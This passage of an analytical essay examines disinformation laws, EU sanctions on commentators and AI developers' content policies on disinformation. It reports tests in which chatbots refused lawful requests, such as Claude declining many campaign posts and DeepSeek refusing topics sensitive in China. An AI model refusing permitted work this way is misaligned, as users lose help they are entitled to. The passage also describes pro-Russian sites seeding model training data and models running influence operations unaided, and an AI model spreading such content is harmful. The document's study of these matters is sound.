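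Colneric and Miron counted 47 individuals under the regime, not all of them listed for disinformation. According to the two members' summary on the German website NachDenkSeiten, they conclude that the sanctions harm free speech disproportionately to the aim of fighting disinformation and breach Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression. They also find the restrictions on EU citizens' freedom of movement unlawful and the legal safeguards inadequate. In their view, terms such as "information manipulation and interference" are so broad that they give the Council almost unlimited discretion. The *Open Letter* quotes them as writing that "the EU has crossed the Rubicon".

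The objection about discretion is convincing for the undefined term but less so for the criteria as a whole, because the Council must still show that a person supported or facilitated something attributable to Russia. How much that requirement protects people depends on what the Council means by "support".

The *Berliner Zeitung* saw the Council's answer to Doğru's lawyers and its written submission to the General Court. In them, the Council argues that it is "not obliged to prove" current links with the Russian government, and that it is enough for a person to support actions attributable to Russia, even indirectly. It says it may rely on any publicly available source and need not wait for a police investigation or a trial. It considers the sanctions preventive rather than criminal, so it does not regard the presumption of innocence as an obstacle. It also argues that the sanctions do not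 directly affect press freedom, because they only freeze assets and restrict entry.

Some of these arguments are sound. A government that had to wait for a criminal verdict could never sanction a propagandist who stays in Moscow, and public sources can be good evidence. The argument about press freedom is much weaker. The Council listed Doğru largely because of what his outlet published, and a journalist nobody may pay will find it hard to keep publishing. The Council says in the recitals of the May 2025 decision that the staff of a banned outlet may continue their research and interviews, but a listed individual can't accept a fee for either.

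Research on Russian influence supports a better defence of the sanctions. A ban on RT does nothing about the seemingly independent foreign media figures whom Melnyk studied. A commentator can move to YouTube, and a blocked website can reappear under another name. Freezing a person's money may disrupt this work when blocking a channel wouldn't, and it can do so without a criminal trial in which an intelligence service would have to expose its sources. It also reaches people whom European courts can't summon.

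These reasons fit Moreau, and perhaps Euromore, better than they fit Doğru and Baud, who live in Berlin and Brussels. National prosecutors could question them, search their accounts with a warrant and charge them if they found illegal secret work for a foreign state. The hidden-payment theory also can't justify a freeze without evidence of a payment, or at least good reason to suspect one. The Council says in Doğru's case that it needn't prove current links at all, so it can't easily defend sanctioning him by citing the danger of hidden agents.

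The General Court upheld sanctions over propaganda in 2017, when it rejected a challenge by Dmitry Kiselyov, whom Putin had appointed to head a state news agency. That post tied him to the Russian government. Nothing the Council has published about Baud shows a comparable tie, so the judges in the pending cases will have to decide how much weaker the connection can be and still justify sanctions.

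In its submission, the Council relies on the EEAS's description of information manipulation as mostly legal behaviour, but under the same description that behaviour is also intentional and coordinated. If the General Court accepts this as the meaning of the undefined term, the Council may have to prove coordination, a requirement it removed from the criteria in May 2025.

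## The argument that the label suppresses dissent, premise by premise

Critics of the Russian laws and critics of the European measures disagree about a lot, but many of them rely on the same argument:

1. A vague category leaves the decision to whoever applies it.
2. In wartime, that body has a stake in the answer.
3. Nobody can settle many of the disputed claims at the time of the decision.
4. People who can't predict the decision stay silent.

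If all this is right, the category will suppress some honest dissent, whatever its authors intended.

Every rule about speech produces some mistakes, and a rule that stops a forged evacuation order may be worth a few of them. The argument is therefore a serious objection only if the mistakes go uncorrected and either are common or fall mainly on one side.

### Vague words and the people who apply them

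The UN Human Rights Committee wants laws to be precise enough for citizens to follow and for officials to tell which expression they may restrict. The *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda* applies this to false news. Four free expression officials adopted it in March 2017 on behalf of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. They wrote that general bans based on "vague and ambiguous ideas", such as "false news" or "non-objective information", are incompatible with international standards and that states should abolish them. The declaration isn't legally binding, but it is the most direct statement by international experts on such laws.

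According to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Chilling Legislation*, 78 countries passed laws against false or misleading information on social media between 2011 and 2022, although some of these laws only promote media literacy or make advertising more transparent. Khan (2021), in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, found that many such laws don't specify what counts as false. Singapore's law, for example, defines a false statement as one that is "false or misleading". Egypt prosecuted journalists and human rights defenders for "false news" after they reported on human rights there. Khan also cites the Committee to Protect Journalists, which counted at least 34 journalists in jail on "fake news" charges in 2020, compared with one in 2012. Some of those governments might have jailed the same people under another law, so the new laws may not have caused every case.

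Lawyers can object that a lot of good law is vague. Drivers have to take "reasonable care", and no statute lists everything this includes. But courts have decided thousands of accident cases and published their reasons, so a driver's lawyer can usually predict the outcome. No comparable body of decisions exists for "information manipulation". The Council of the EU gives a paragraph or two of reasons for each name it lists, and judges have barely begun to review them.

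Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko (2026) conclude in *Chilling Effect and Fake News Laws* that laws against harmful falsehoods don't inevitably silence people. They compared the laws of seven jurisdictions in East and Southeast Asia and rated the chilling effect as high in China and Singapore, for example, and moderate in Japan and Taiwan. The laws in all seven had ambiguities that let the authorities enforce them as they liked. But much depends on a law's design, including whether the state must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, meant harm and caused it. The ratings come from legal texts and cases, so they measure the risk of silencing people, not how many kept quiet.

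Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko also distinguish vagueness from breadth. A ban on all lies would be clear but far too broad. Vague terms give officials discretion, but so does control over what counts as proof, as under Russia's Article 207.3.

### A judge with a stake in the answer

Khan (2022) writes in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts* that all states produce propaganda to some extent. Her examples include Mali, which banned French channels for "false allegations" that its army had abused people, and Kyrgyzstan, which prosecuted an independent outlet because its article about border fighting with Tajikistan didn't match the official version. Her 2021 report describes a "true news information team" in Myanmar's military that posted doctored and mislabelled photographs during the Rohingya crisis.

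One objection is that a government at war often knows more than anyone else. It has satellite images, intercepted calls and reports from its own units, and a judge can't visit the front to check. It also has some reason to be accurate, since people stop believing a ministry that gets caught lying. But superior knowledge only justifies hearing the ministry as a witness, not letting it decide the case. The ministry also often most wants to hide the facts it knows best, such as its own losses and what its own missiles hit.

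Restrictions on speech still need an outside check during war. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend part of its free speech obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but Khan notes that the measures must be temporary, proportionate and strictly required by the situation. The UN Human Rights Committee also refuses to give governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning the benefit of the doubt, on whether a restriction was necessary.

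The EU is not fighting in Ukraine, but its member governments have sided with Ukraine and have to defend that policy to their voters. In *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the European Union*, a paper for the Irish think tank IIEA, Allen objects that the Council created the power to ban outlets and then gave it to itself. The regulation refers to the "manipulation and distortion of facts" without explaining how to recognise it or how much of it justifies a ban. The Council could therefore ban one outlet and tolerate a worse one. Allen goes too far in writing that the Council doesn't have to provide evidence, because the General Court did examine RT France's broadcasts, though only after the ban had taken effect.

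Under the OSCE declaration's stricter standard, a state may withdraw a foreign broadcaster's retransmission rights only if a court or another independent body has found serious and persistent breaches and other remedies have demonstrably failed. The Council is not such a body. Britain came closer to the standard. According to Krotoszynski and colleagues, its media regulator, Ofcom, issued decisions on 29 individual RT programmes and revoked RT's licences over breaches of the rules on impartiality and accuracy. Ofcom's staff weren't free of all pressure either, since they lived in a country that strongly supported Ukraine, but they applied rules that existed before the war and covered every British broadcaster.

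### Claims that nobody can settle in time

The Nord Stream trial is still going on more than four years after the explosions, and some claims about the war will take longer to settle. But Khan's claim that it is impossible to draw clear lines between fact and falsehood is exaggerated as a general statement. A city council can usually establish within an hour that it never issued an evacuation order bearing its seal, and a photographer can produce the original of a doctored picture.

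A rule could cover only claims like these. The UN Human Rights Committee recommends something similar for defamation. It says defamation law shouldn't apply to statements nobody can verify, and that states should consider not penalising people who publish false statements about public figures in error and without malice. If legislators wrote the same protections into rules on disinformation, and officials permitted unproven claims, the third premise would lose most of its force.

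The difficulty is that someone has to act quickly, while the evidence is still poor. Khan calls access to reliable information a "survival right" in wartime, because false reports about where the fighting is, or which areas are safe, can lead civilians into danger. A correction that arrives a week later is no use to people like those she mentions, who were trying to leave Mariupol. This urgency is a good reason for a public warning, or perhaps for hiding a post until somebody has checked it, because officials can reverse either. A prosecutor, however, can wait until the facts are clear.

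### An invented example with 1,000 claims

The first three premises are about how mistakes happen, and simple arithmetic, using only invented numbers, shows how many there could be.

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 disputed claims about a war. Of these, 100 are deliberate falsehoods, and the other 900 are true statements, honest mistakes and claims that nobody can settle yet. She correctly flags 90 per cent of the deliberate falsehoods, which is 90 claims, and wrongly flags only 10 per cent of the rest, which is also 90. Half of her 180 flags are therefore wrong.

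This happens because deliberate falsehoods are rare among the claims she reviews. If they made up 500 of the 1,000, the same reviewer would flag 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so only a tenth of her flags would be mistakes. She would do about as well with the original mix if she wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the honest claims. Anyone who proposes a disinformation rule should therefore say how common deliberate falsehood is among the claims reviewers will see, and how accurate the reviewers are.

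Suppose that 600 of the 900 honest claims agree with the government's account and 300 contradict it. A reviewer whose mistakes were random would wrongly flag 60 of the claims that agree and 30 of those that contradict. A reviewer who trusts official sources might wrongly flag 6 that agree and 84 that contradict, and the ten deliberate falsehoods she missed could all be the government's own. She still wrongly flags 90 honest claims, and her overall error rate is still 10 per cent, so an audit that looked only at that rate would not reveal that 84 of the 90 people she wronged are dissenters.

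The example doesn't show that the reviewer should stop. She also caught 90 lies, and if a flag means only a note under a post, a reader may well accept one wrong note for each correct one, though the same ratio would be intolerable in a criminal court. The real rates for claims about Ukraine could be much better or worse than these.

The reviewer's statistics also leave out people who decide not to speak. If half of the 300 honest dissenters stopped making such claims and she kept flagging the rest at the same rate, her wrong flags would fall from 90 to 48, and she would seem to have improved.

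### Whether people actually stay silent

Human rights courts treat the threat of punishment as a harm in itself. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, found that Turkey had violated a historian's freedom of expression because repeated criminal charges kept him under a permanent threat of prosecution (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025). But a court can recognise a chilling effect without measuring it, and the measurements are less clear than lawyers tend to assume.

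The most careful experiment is about surveillance, not speech laws. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023. They sent each person 19 prompts and randomly chose each time whether to show them an account of how states and companies collect people's data. When people saw more of these accounts than usual, they felt less comfortable sharing opinions, looking things up and disclosing personal information online. But the people who saw the most accounts over the six weeks weren't reliably less comfortable than the others. The researchers asked people how comfortable they felt, which isn't the same as measuring what they went on to post.

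Festic and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, and those closest to the fourth premise found little:

- Maaß and colleagues (2024) compared more than seven million comments on ten German Facebook pages before and after a law that aimed to reduce hate speech on social media. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, and they found no other sign of self-censorship.
- Stoycheff (2023) showed 540 Americans a website notice about either surveillance or content moderation. People disliked both, but only the surveillance notice had a chilling effect.
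- Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong twice, before and after its national security law took effect, and found no direct effect on what people expressed. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but that fear went with more care about privacy and more political activity.

The Hong Kong result should be read with some caution, because the most frightened people are probably the least likely to answer questions about politics. According to Lantern, an online digest of censorship research, another 2023 study concluded that the same law had suppressed even discussion of COVID-19, a topic the law may not clearly cover.

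The evidence from Russia is mixed too. *Reviewing War* (2023) looked at posts on the Russian social network VKontakte and found the words "assault", "invasion" and "declaration of war" 2,813 times, although using them could bring a fine. The official term, "special military operation", appeared 179 times. The law seems to have failed to control people's vocabulary, but the words don't identify critics, because most of the war-related posts were in line with Russian propaganda. People also wrote about the war in restaurant reviews on Tripadvisor and Google Maps, possibly because Russia had blocked other platforms. *Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* (2023) cites experiments suggesting that a significant share of Russians hide their real views of the war.

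The fourth premise is therefore plausible where people risk prison but unproven for milder measures. None of these studies compares what European commentators said before and after the Council froze a colleague's bank account. Some may have become more careful, while others may have become more active, as the Hong Kong respondents did.

### What Russia and the EU have in common

A serious objection to applying the same four premises to Russia and the EU is that it makes very different systems look alike. Russia imprisons its citizens, sometimes for statements that were true and often for statements that its courts refused to check. Defendants there have almost no chance of acquittal. No EU law makes it a crime to say that NATO provoked the invasion. Parties that oppose arming Ukraine sit in European parliaments, and two members of the European Parliament commissioned and published a legal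 argument against the EU's own sanctions. A Russian politician who published a similar argument against Russia's laws on speech about the army would risk prosecution under those laws.

The scale is also different. The EU's list for Russian hybrid activities names 80 people, not all of them for speech, whereas monitors have counted more than 10,000 cases over anti-war speech in Russia. Khan writes that Russia's law produced a "total information blackout", but says only that people have questioned whether the EU's bans were necessary and proportionate. But she adds that banning a media outlet is "rarely justified", and that Europe has independent journalists and fact-checkers who could have answered RT.

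This objection refutes the claim that Russia and the EU are doing the same thing. It also means that Russia is poor evidence for the argument itself, which concludes that the category suppresses dissent whatever its drafters intended. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's measures were part of a campaign to suppress dissent, so they can't show that well-meant rules have the same effect.

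The better evidence comes from governments that were trying to resist Russian propaganda. Latvia's regulator revoked the licence of an exiled Russian channel that opposed the war, and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation listed Edward Luttwak, who had lobbied for more weapons for Ukraine. These cases show that well-meaning officials facing a real enemy can misjudge people on their own side.

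Russia and the EU do share some of the conditions that produce such mistakes. In both, officials with a stake in the war make the first decision, which takes effect before an independent court has reviewed it. Neither "discrediting" the army nor "information manipulation" is defined clearly enough for a commentator to know where the limit is. Officials in both can also treat a person's agreement with the enemy's storyline as evidence against them.

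The consequences differ. A European on the sanctions list loses money and freedom of movement, which is a severe penalty, but their opinions stay legal and they can publish a complaint about the Council the same day. Judges independent of the Council can annul its decision, though they can be very slow, as the Latvian courts were in TV Rain's case.

The EU's legal position on war propaganda is also less secure than the RT France judgment suggests. The General Court applied the Covenant's ban on war propaganda to a war that had already begun. Khan, reporting two weeks after the judgment, wrote that the ban is understood to cover only incitement to a war of aggression, "not propaganda during war". She acknowledges that some states and companies are confused about its scope. If she is right, the Council must rely on the ordinary necessity test, for which its evidence of harm was thin.

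Allen worries less about RT than about a future government with less respect for its critics, which could inherit the same powers if they are not firmly limited. The EU's measures have already expanded, first to more outlets and then to individuals, including EU citizens. This gives the warning some support, though warnings of this kind are easy to make and hard to disprove. The courts that make the EU so different from Russia would also have to stop any further expansion, so their delays matter more than they would in a system that rarely used these powers.

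### The cost of leaving covert operations alone

It would still be unsafe for governments to do nothing. States have far more money and reach than ordinary liars, and Khan notes that digital technology helps them interfere in foreign conflicts in ways that are hard to trace. She cites reports of such operations in Libya, Mali, Syria and Yemen, which she says the people involved hotly contest. One report she cites, by the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes French and Russian influence operations competing for African audiences, so the problem isn't confined to authoritarian states.

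Failing to act against disinformation can also silence people. In her 2021 report, Khan describes smear campaigns that make journalists more afraid to do their jobs and campaigns of sexist falsehoods meant to drive women out of public life. In the United States, racially targeted disinformation has discouraged people from voting. A government that refuses to act because it fears chilling speech may leave its critics exposed to others who try to silence them.

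Still, not all of these harms require a law against disinformation. Some of the worst cases in Khan's reports, including those from Ethiopia and Myanmar, involve incitement to violence, which international law already requires states to prohibit whether the words are true or false. She accepts narrow, temporary rules against falsehoods that threaten the integrity of an election. It is also unclear how much damage the remaining falsehoods do. She cites research suggesting that only a small proportion of people see disinformation, although that can be enough to do harm in a close election or a panicking city.

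Norway and Switzerland decided in 2022 not to ban RT and Sputnik. According to Koltay's *Censorship as a Tool Against State Disinformation*, the Norwegian regulator thought the public could resist manipulation and that the outlets didn't threaten the basic functions of society. The Swiss government considered it more effective to answer false information with facts. These were judgements rather than measurements, made by two rich countries with strong media. A country with a weaker press, or with Russian troops at its border, could reasonably decide that it had less room for error.

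The four premises also apply much less well to the covert part of these operations. As with hidden payments, investigators can often establish whether one agency runs 500 accounts under invented names without deciding who is right about the war. An honest dissenter who posts under her own name or a single pseudonym can be fairly sure that a rule against such networks doesn't apply to her.

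## What AI developers' policies prohibit

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a separate section on covert networks to its usage policy. It had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already prohibited this, but in scattered passages on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The new section covers people who hide who is behind a message or use fake accounts to make a view look more popular than it is, so Anthropic can apply it without deciding whether the message is true.

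Anthropic also kept its section on disinformation, though, and there somebody does have to decide.

### Anthropic: misleading is enough

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, forbids users to create or spread "deceptive or misleading information" about a person, a group or an "entity", such as an organisation. The ban also covers such information about events, laws and official procedures. It also prohibits "conspiratorial narratives" meant to target someone, and false or misleading information on health and science.

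"Deceptive" suggests intent, but the prohibition covers information that is deceptive or misleading, and an honest person can mislead others by mistake. Anthropic's policy applies even if there is no harm. The speaker's identity matters only in the item on impersonation and fake personas.

The wording has become broader since mid-2025. In the version that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues quote, the ban applied to people who "create and disseminate" such information, and it didn't mention events. It now also covers someone who has Claude write a misleading text and never shows it to anyone. The addition of "events" may change little for people writing about a war, since a false report of a shelling was usually already about an "entity", the army that fired.

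In June 2024 Anthropic's heading for this section was "Do Not Spread Misinformation". It is now "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation", which is narrower because disinformation normally implies an intent to deceive. The items on general information and on health still don't require that intent.

Anthropic has relaxed its rules on political persuasion. It used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company acknowledged users' complaints that this hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 it prohibited only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. In November 2026 it also lifted the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

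A campaign can therefore use Claude to persuade people openly, but not to spread "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including information about policies. This prohibition also applies whether or not the campaign intends to mislead. Supporters and opponents of arming Ukraine regularly call each other's claims about doing so misleading.

Users also may not have Claude "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", so a regulator like Roskomnadzor would break the terms by using it to search for anti-war posts. But Anthropic may sign contracts with some government customers that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The policy doesn't rule out adapting the disinformation section in these contracts.

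### OpenAI: deceit and campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, no longer contain the word "disinformation", and they do not contain "misinformation" either. Users may not use OpenAI's services "to manipulate or deceive people", and the examples include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

In mid-2025 OpenAI still prohibited disinformation and misinformation by name but did not define them. It probably dropped the terms on 29 October 2025, when it introduced one set of rules for all its products. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from 7 November 2025 already has the current clauses on deceit and campaigning.

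The new wording is better for honest dissenters. Deceit normally requires intent, so the ban doesn't cover someone who sincerely repeats a wrong casualty figure. But OpenAI doesn't define deceit either, or explain what would count as evidence of it. The only harm it mentions is to people's ability to "make decisions about their lives and their communities", which is very general.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about persuasion, and its rules apply even to true messages. It prohibits "political campaigning", which OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use its tools to brainstorm slogans or to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign emails or adverts at scale, or to work out which voter should receive which message.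 Those uses remain prohibited even if a person checks each tailored message before it goes out. The ban applies to every user, not only official campaigns.

OpenAI's ban on mass-producing election messages with ChatGPT applies equally to a German party that opposes arming Ukraine and one that supports it. OpenAI doesn't have to judge which of them is right, which is an advantage over a rule on disinformation. But the ban also covers messages that are entirely true, and it probably hurts small parties more than rich ones, which can pay people to write.

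The limit isn't entirely clear. OpenAI lists "posts" and "comments" among the things people may not create, but it also tells campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a process for messaging at scale. A voter who wants help with a single post for her candidate is probably allowed to get it, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

### The other six developers

The table gives the current rules for OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other six companies, it gives the rules as they stood in May and June 2025, when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected them.

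| Developer | Rules as of | What the company prohibits | Does it explain the term? | Does it name a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Deceit, impersonation, campaigning at scale | Only "political campaigning" | Only in very general terms |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Disinformation, deceptive campaigns | Yes, with lists of examples | Harm to democratic processes, for part of the ban |
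| Google | May–June 2025 | Disinformation or misleading uses | In general terms | Harm to health, for part of the ban |
| Mistral | May–June 2025 | Disinformation or misleading uses | In general terms | Harm to health and civic processes, for part of the ban |
| DeepSeek | May–June 2025 | Disinformation or misleading uses | In general terms | No |
| Meta | May–June 2025 | Disinformation or misinformation | No | No |
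| Alibaba | May–June 2025 | Disinformation or misinformation | No | No |
| xAI | May–June 2025 | Misleading people about what an output is and where it came from | No rule on disinformation | No |

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, was the only one of the eight without a rule on disinformation. It told users, "Don't mislead people as to the nature and source of Outputs, including images." A user who passed off a generated picture of a burning tank as a photograph would break that rule. Someone who used Grok to help write a false account of a battle and published it openly as her own, AI-assisted text probably wouldn't.

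Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the seven companies with disinformation rules both clearly defined the term and stated the harm it wanted to prevent, even though they counted any real indication of what the word covered as a definition. They rated Anthropic's definition as the most detailed.

The assessment of necessity was even more generous. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all received credit for weighing the available tools, choosing the least intrusive one and showing that it worked. None of their policies contained such an analysis, and the credit was based on technical documents and public statements about refusing less often. Meta, for example, had reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7 per cent with Llama 3.3 to below 2 per cent with Llama 4. This is evidence that Meta made its model less restrictive, but not that the remaining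 refusals prevent any harm.

Calvet-Bademunt returned to the subject in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. He turns Article 19's requirements of legality, legitimacy and necessity into "checkable criteria" that technical teams can use when they draft rules and enforcement guidance. He applied these criteria to the public policies of eight leading providers as they stood on 21 January 2026, and repeatedly found vague prohibitions, "under-specified theories of harm" and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives.

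OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their policies since that date. Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns addresses the complaint about vagueness well because it gives concrete examples, from fake reviews to groups of websites made to look like unconnected sources so that search engines and chatbots will repeat their claims. The complaint about harm still applies, since neither company ties its general ban on deceit or disinformation to a particular danger.

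OpenAI uses a less restrictive alternative for images. When someone asks for a picture of election interference, its tools now produce a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic one, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This makes people less likely to mistake the picture for evidence, and OpenAI wants it to leave room for social commentary. A developer could do much the same for invented war scenes.

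### One clause and three requests

Anthropic's ban on "deceptive or misleading information" about events is a fair example of a broad clause. Suppose a chatbot's developer applies that clause when three people ask the chatbot for help with texts about the war in Ukraine.

A satirist might ask a model for a communiqué in which a general celebrates the capture of an empty car park as a historic victory. Whether it misleads anyone depends on how she publishes it, which the model can't know. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but only in the item on impersonation, so the exemption may not limit the general ban. It also covers only disclosed satire, and much satire is funny because nobody announces it.

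Suppose an opponent of the war then asks for a leaflet stating that 4,300 Russian soldiers died in the first three days of the invasion. The figure comes from the Ukrainian government, and Aleksandra Skochilenko used it on her price tags. If the leaflet names the source, it is hardly misleading. If it presents the number as established fact, a strict reviewer could call it misleading, because the clause applies even if the information isn't verifiably false and the writer believes it. The decision would then depend on whose casualty figures the reviewer trusts. A model could avoid the problem by writing the leaflet and attributing the figure to the Ukrainian government.

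Anthropic also says users may not "violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". If the writer of the leaflet is in Russia, an anti-war leaflet can break the law on discrediting the army whatever number it contains. Read literally, Anthropic's policy would then prohibit what Russia prohibits. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since it also forbids people to use Claude for government censorship, but the policy contains no exception for laws that violate human rights.

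The third person wants a notice on a ministry's letterhead ordering the residents of a border town to leave. The broad clause covers this, as do Anthropic's narrower bans on impersonating real organisations and falsifying government documents. OpenAI's ban on impersonation would cover it too. A reviewer needs to know whether the ministry issued the notice and whether the user means to pass it off as real, since a film prop would be harmless. The reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the military situation.

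The broad clause is therefore not needed to prohibit the forged notice, and it shouldn't stop the satire. It does help against a person who invents a massacre and publishes the story under her own name, because no rule on impersonation covers her. But it also covers the leaflet. A requirement that the user knows the claim is false would distinguish the leaflet from the invented massacre.

### Why companies write broad rules

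Companies have explained their political restrictions more fully than their bans on disinformation. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI wrote that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion" and wouldn't allow applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more. Its stated reason now is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic justified its old ban on campaign content by citing unknown risks to democratic processes. Caution made sense when hardly anyone had studied these systems, but OpenAI hasn't explained what it would need to learn, or how far society would have to adapt, before it lifted the restriction.

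There is some evidence that the risk is real. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a multi-step political influence operation without human direction. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but that without them, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half. It adds that the models would still need substantial human direction. These results are a good argument for rules against covert campaigns, but a much weaker one for a rule against misleading statements, because such campaigns can use accurate statements.

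Broad wording also lets a developer act against a scheme that nobody foresaw, whereas people can learn from a very exact rule how to get around it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues point to less public-spirited motives, such as protecting the company's reputation and avoiding regulators' attention. Refusing a lawful request usually annoys one user, while an embarrassing answer can end up in the newspapers.

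Violations are much rarer in Anthropic's data than in the invented example with 1,000 claims, so a broad rule's mistakes matter even more. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent included requests that broke the company's election rules, so there were roughly 250 election conversations for every violation. If Claude wrongly refused only 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, it would turn away two or three people for each real violation.

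Claude may well do better than that. In April 2026 Anthropic tested two models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, which included requests for campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time. But a model with a perfect score on 300 legitimate requests could still have a true error rate of close to 1 per cent. Election misinformation is also often easy to recognise, since a polling date is either right or wrong. A model that handles such requests well might do worse with casualty figures.

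### What the models accepted in 2025

A policy describes what a company may punish, but its model may refuse more or fewer requests than the policy suggests. Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent the same 64 lawful but controversial requests to a model from each of the eight companies. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. The topics included whether Russia or Ukraine was responsible for the war, whether COVID-19 had leaked from a Chinese laboratory and whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments.

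An answer that did what the user asked but added counterarguments counted as an acceptance.

| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All requests accepted | All requests, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral, Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
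| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Every model except Grok and DeepSeek's refused to write posts more often than it refused to give arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 would explain the case for any of the positions but declined to write 17 of the 40 posts. This makes some sense because people can publish a post as it stands, and a false one could spread. But they can also turn a list of arguments into a post in five minutes, so the refusals mostly inconvenience people who write badly or in a second language.

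GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model have the same total, 80 per cent, but GPT-5 is wary of advocacy, while DeepSeek's model avoids topics that the Chinese government forbids. All of GPT-5's 13 refusals concerned posts. DeepSeek's model also refused five requests for arguments, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs. Alibaba's refusals of arguments followed the same pattern.

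The results also don't closely match the wording of the policies. Anthropic had the most detailed definition of disinformation, and its models had one of the lowest acceptance rates, while Meta had no definition and its models accepted nearly every request. Developers evidently determine much of what a model will accept during training. A clearer policy would help users understand why a company had closed their account, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model more willing to write what they ask for.

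Refusals had been far more common a year and a half earlier. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama 2024) examined six chatbots, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the companies both clearly defined disinformation and set out the harms it might cause. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of the requests. They were also generally willing to write in favour of one side of an argument but not the other, though the paper calls this evidence anecdotal. One-sided refusals are more worrying than frequent ones, because a model that refuses to write anything about a war at least doesn't favour either side.

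At that time Claude wrote none of the requested Facebook posts, but by 2025 it wrote 58 per cent. Google's rate for posts rose from 33 to 85 per cent. The researchers had added requests in the meantime, so the two years aren't strictly comparable, but the new requests alone are unlikely to explain changes this large.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits. They wrote only in English and sent each request once, although a model can answer the same request differently a second time. They didn't continue any conversation after the first answer, and they chose the topics by agreement among themselves. They used the developer interface (API) rather than the chat window, but a check with 12 requests per model found no significant difference between the two. All eight companies' models have also changed quickly. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with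 several newer versions.

The test also didn't measure disinformation rules alone. The researchers built it on their earlier work on "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial statements that may hurt people but don't incite hatred, so a model might refuse a post about transgender athletes for reasons unrelated to falsehood. The percentages combine all the topics, so they don't show which models would write a post blaming Russia for the war but refuse to write one blaming Ukraine. The posts that models did write weren't necessarily accurate.

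## How the category shapes training data and model answers

A model that agrees to write about the war may still repeat false claims from its training data or a web search. Since early 2025, much of the research on this risk has dealt with Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth". Developers can remove such sites from training data. The Latvian company Tilde also removed whole subjects, including the war, from its Russian text.

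### A network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network started in April 2022 and had grown to about 150 sites in dozens of languages by early 2025, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites. NewsGuard found that the network only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and that it put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign influence online, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

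Few people read these sites. One English-language site had an average of 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed at AI models rather than people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. In theory, a model trained on thousands of seemingly separate sites that carry the same claim becomes more likely to repeat that claim.

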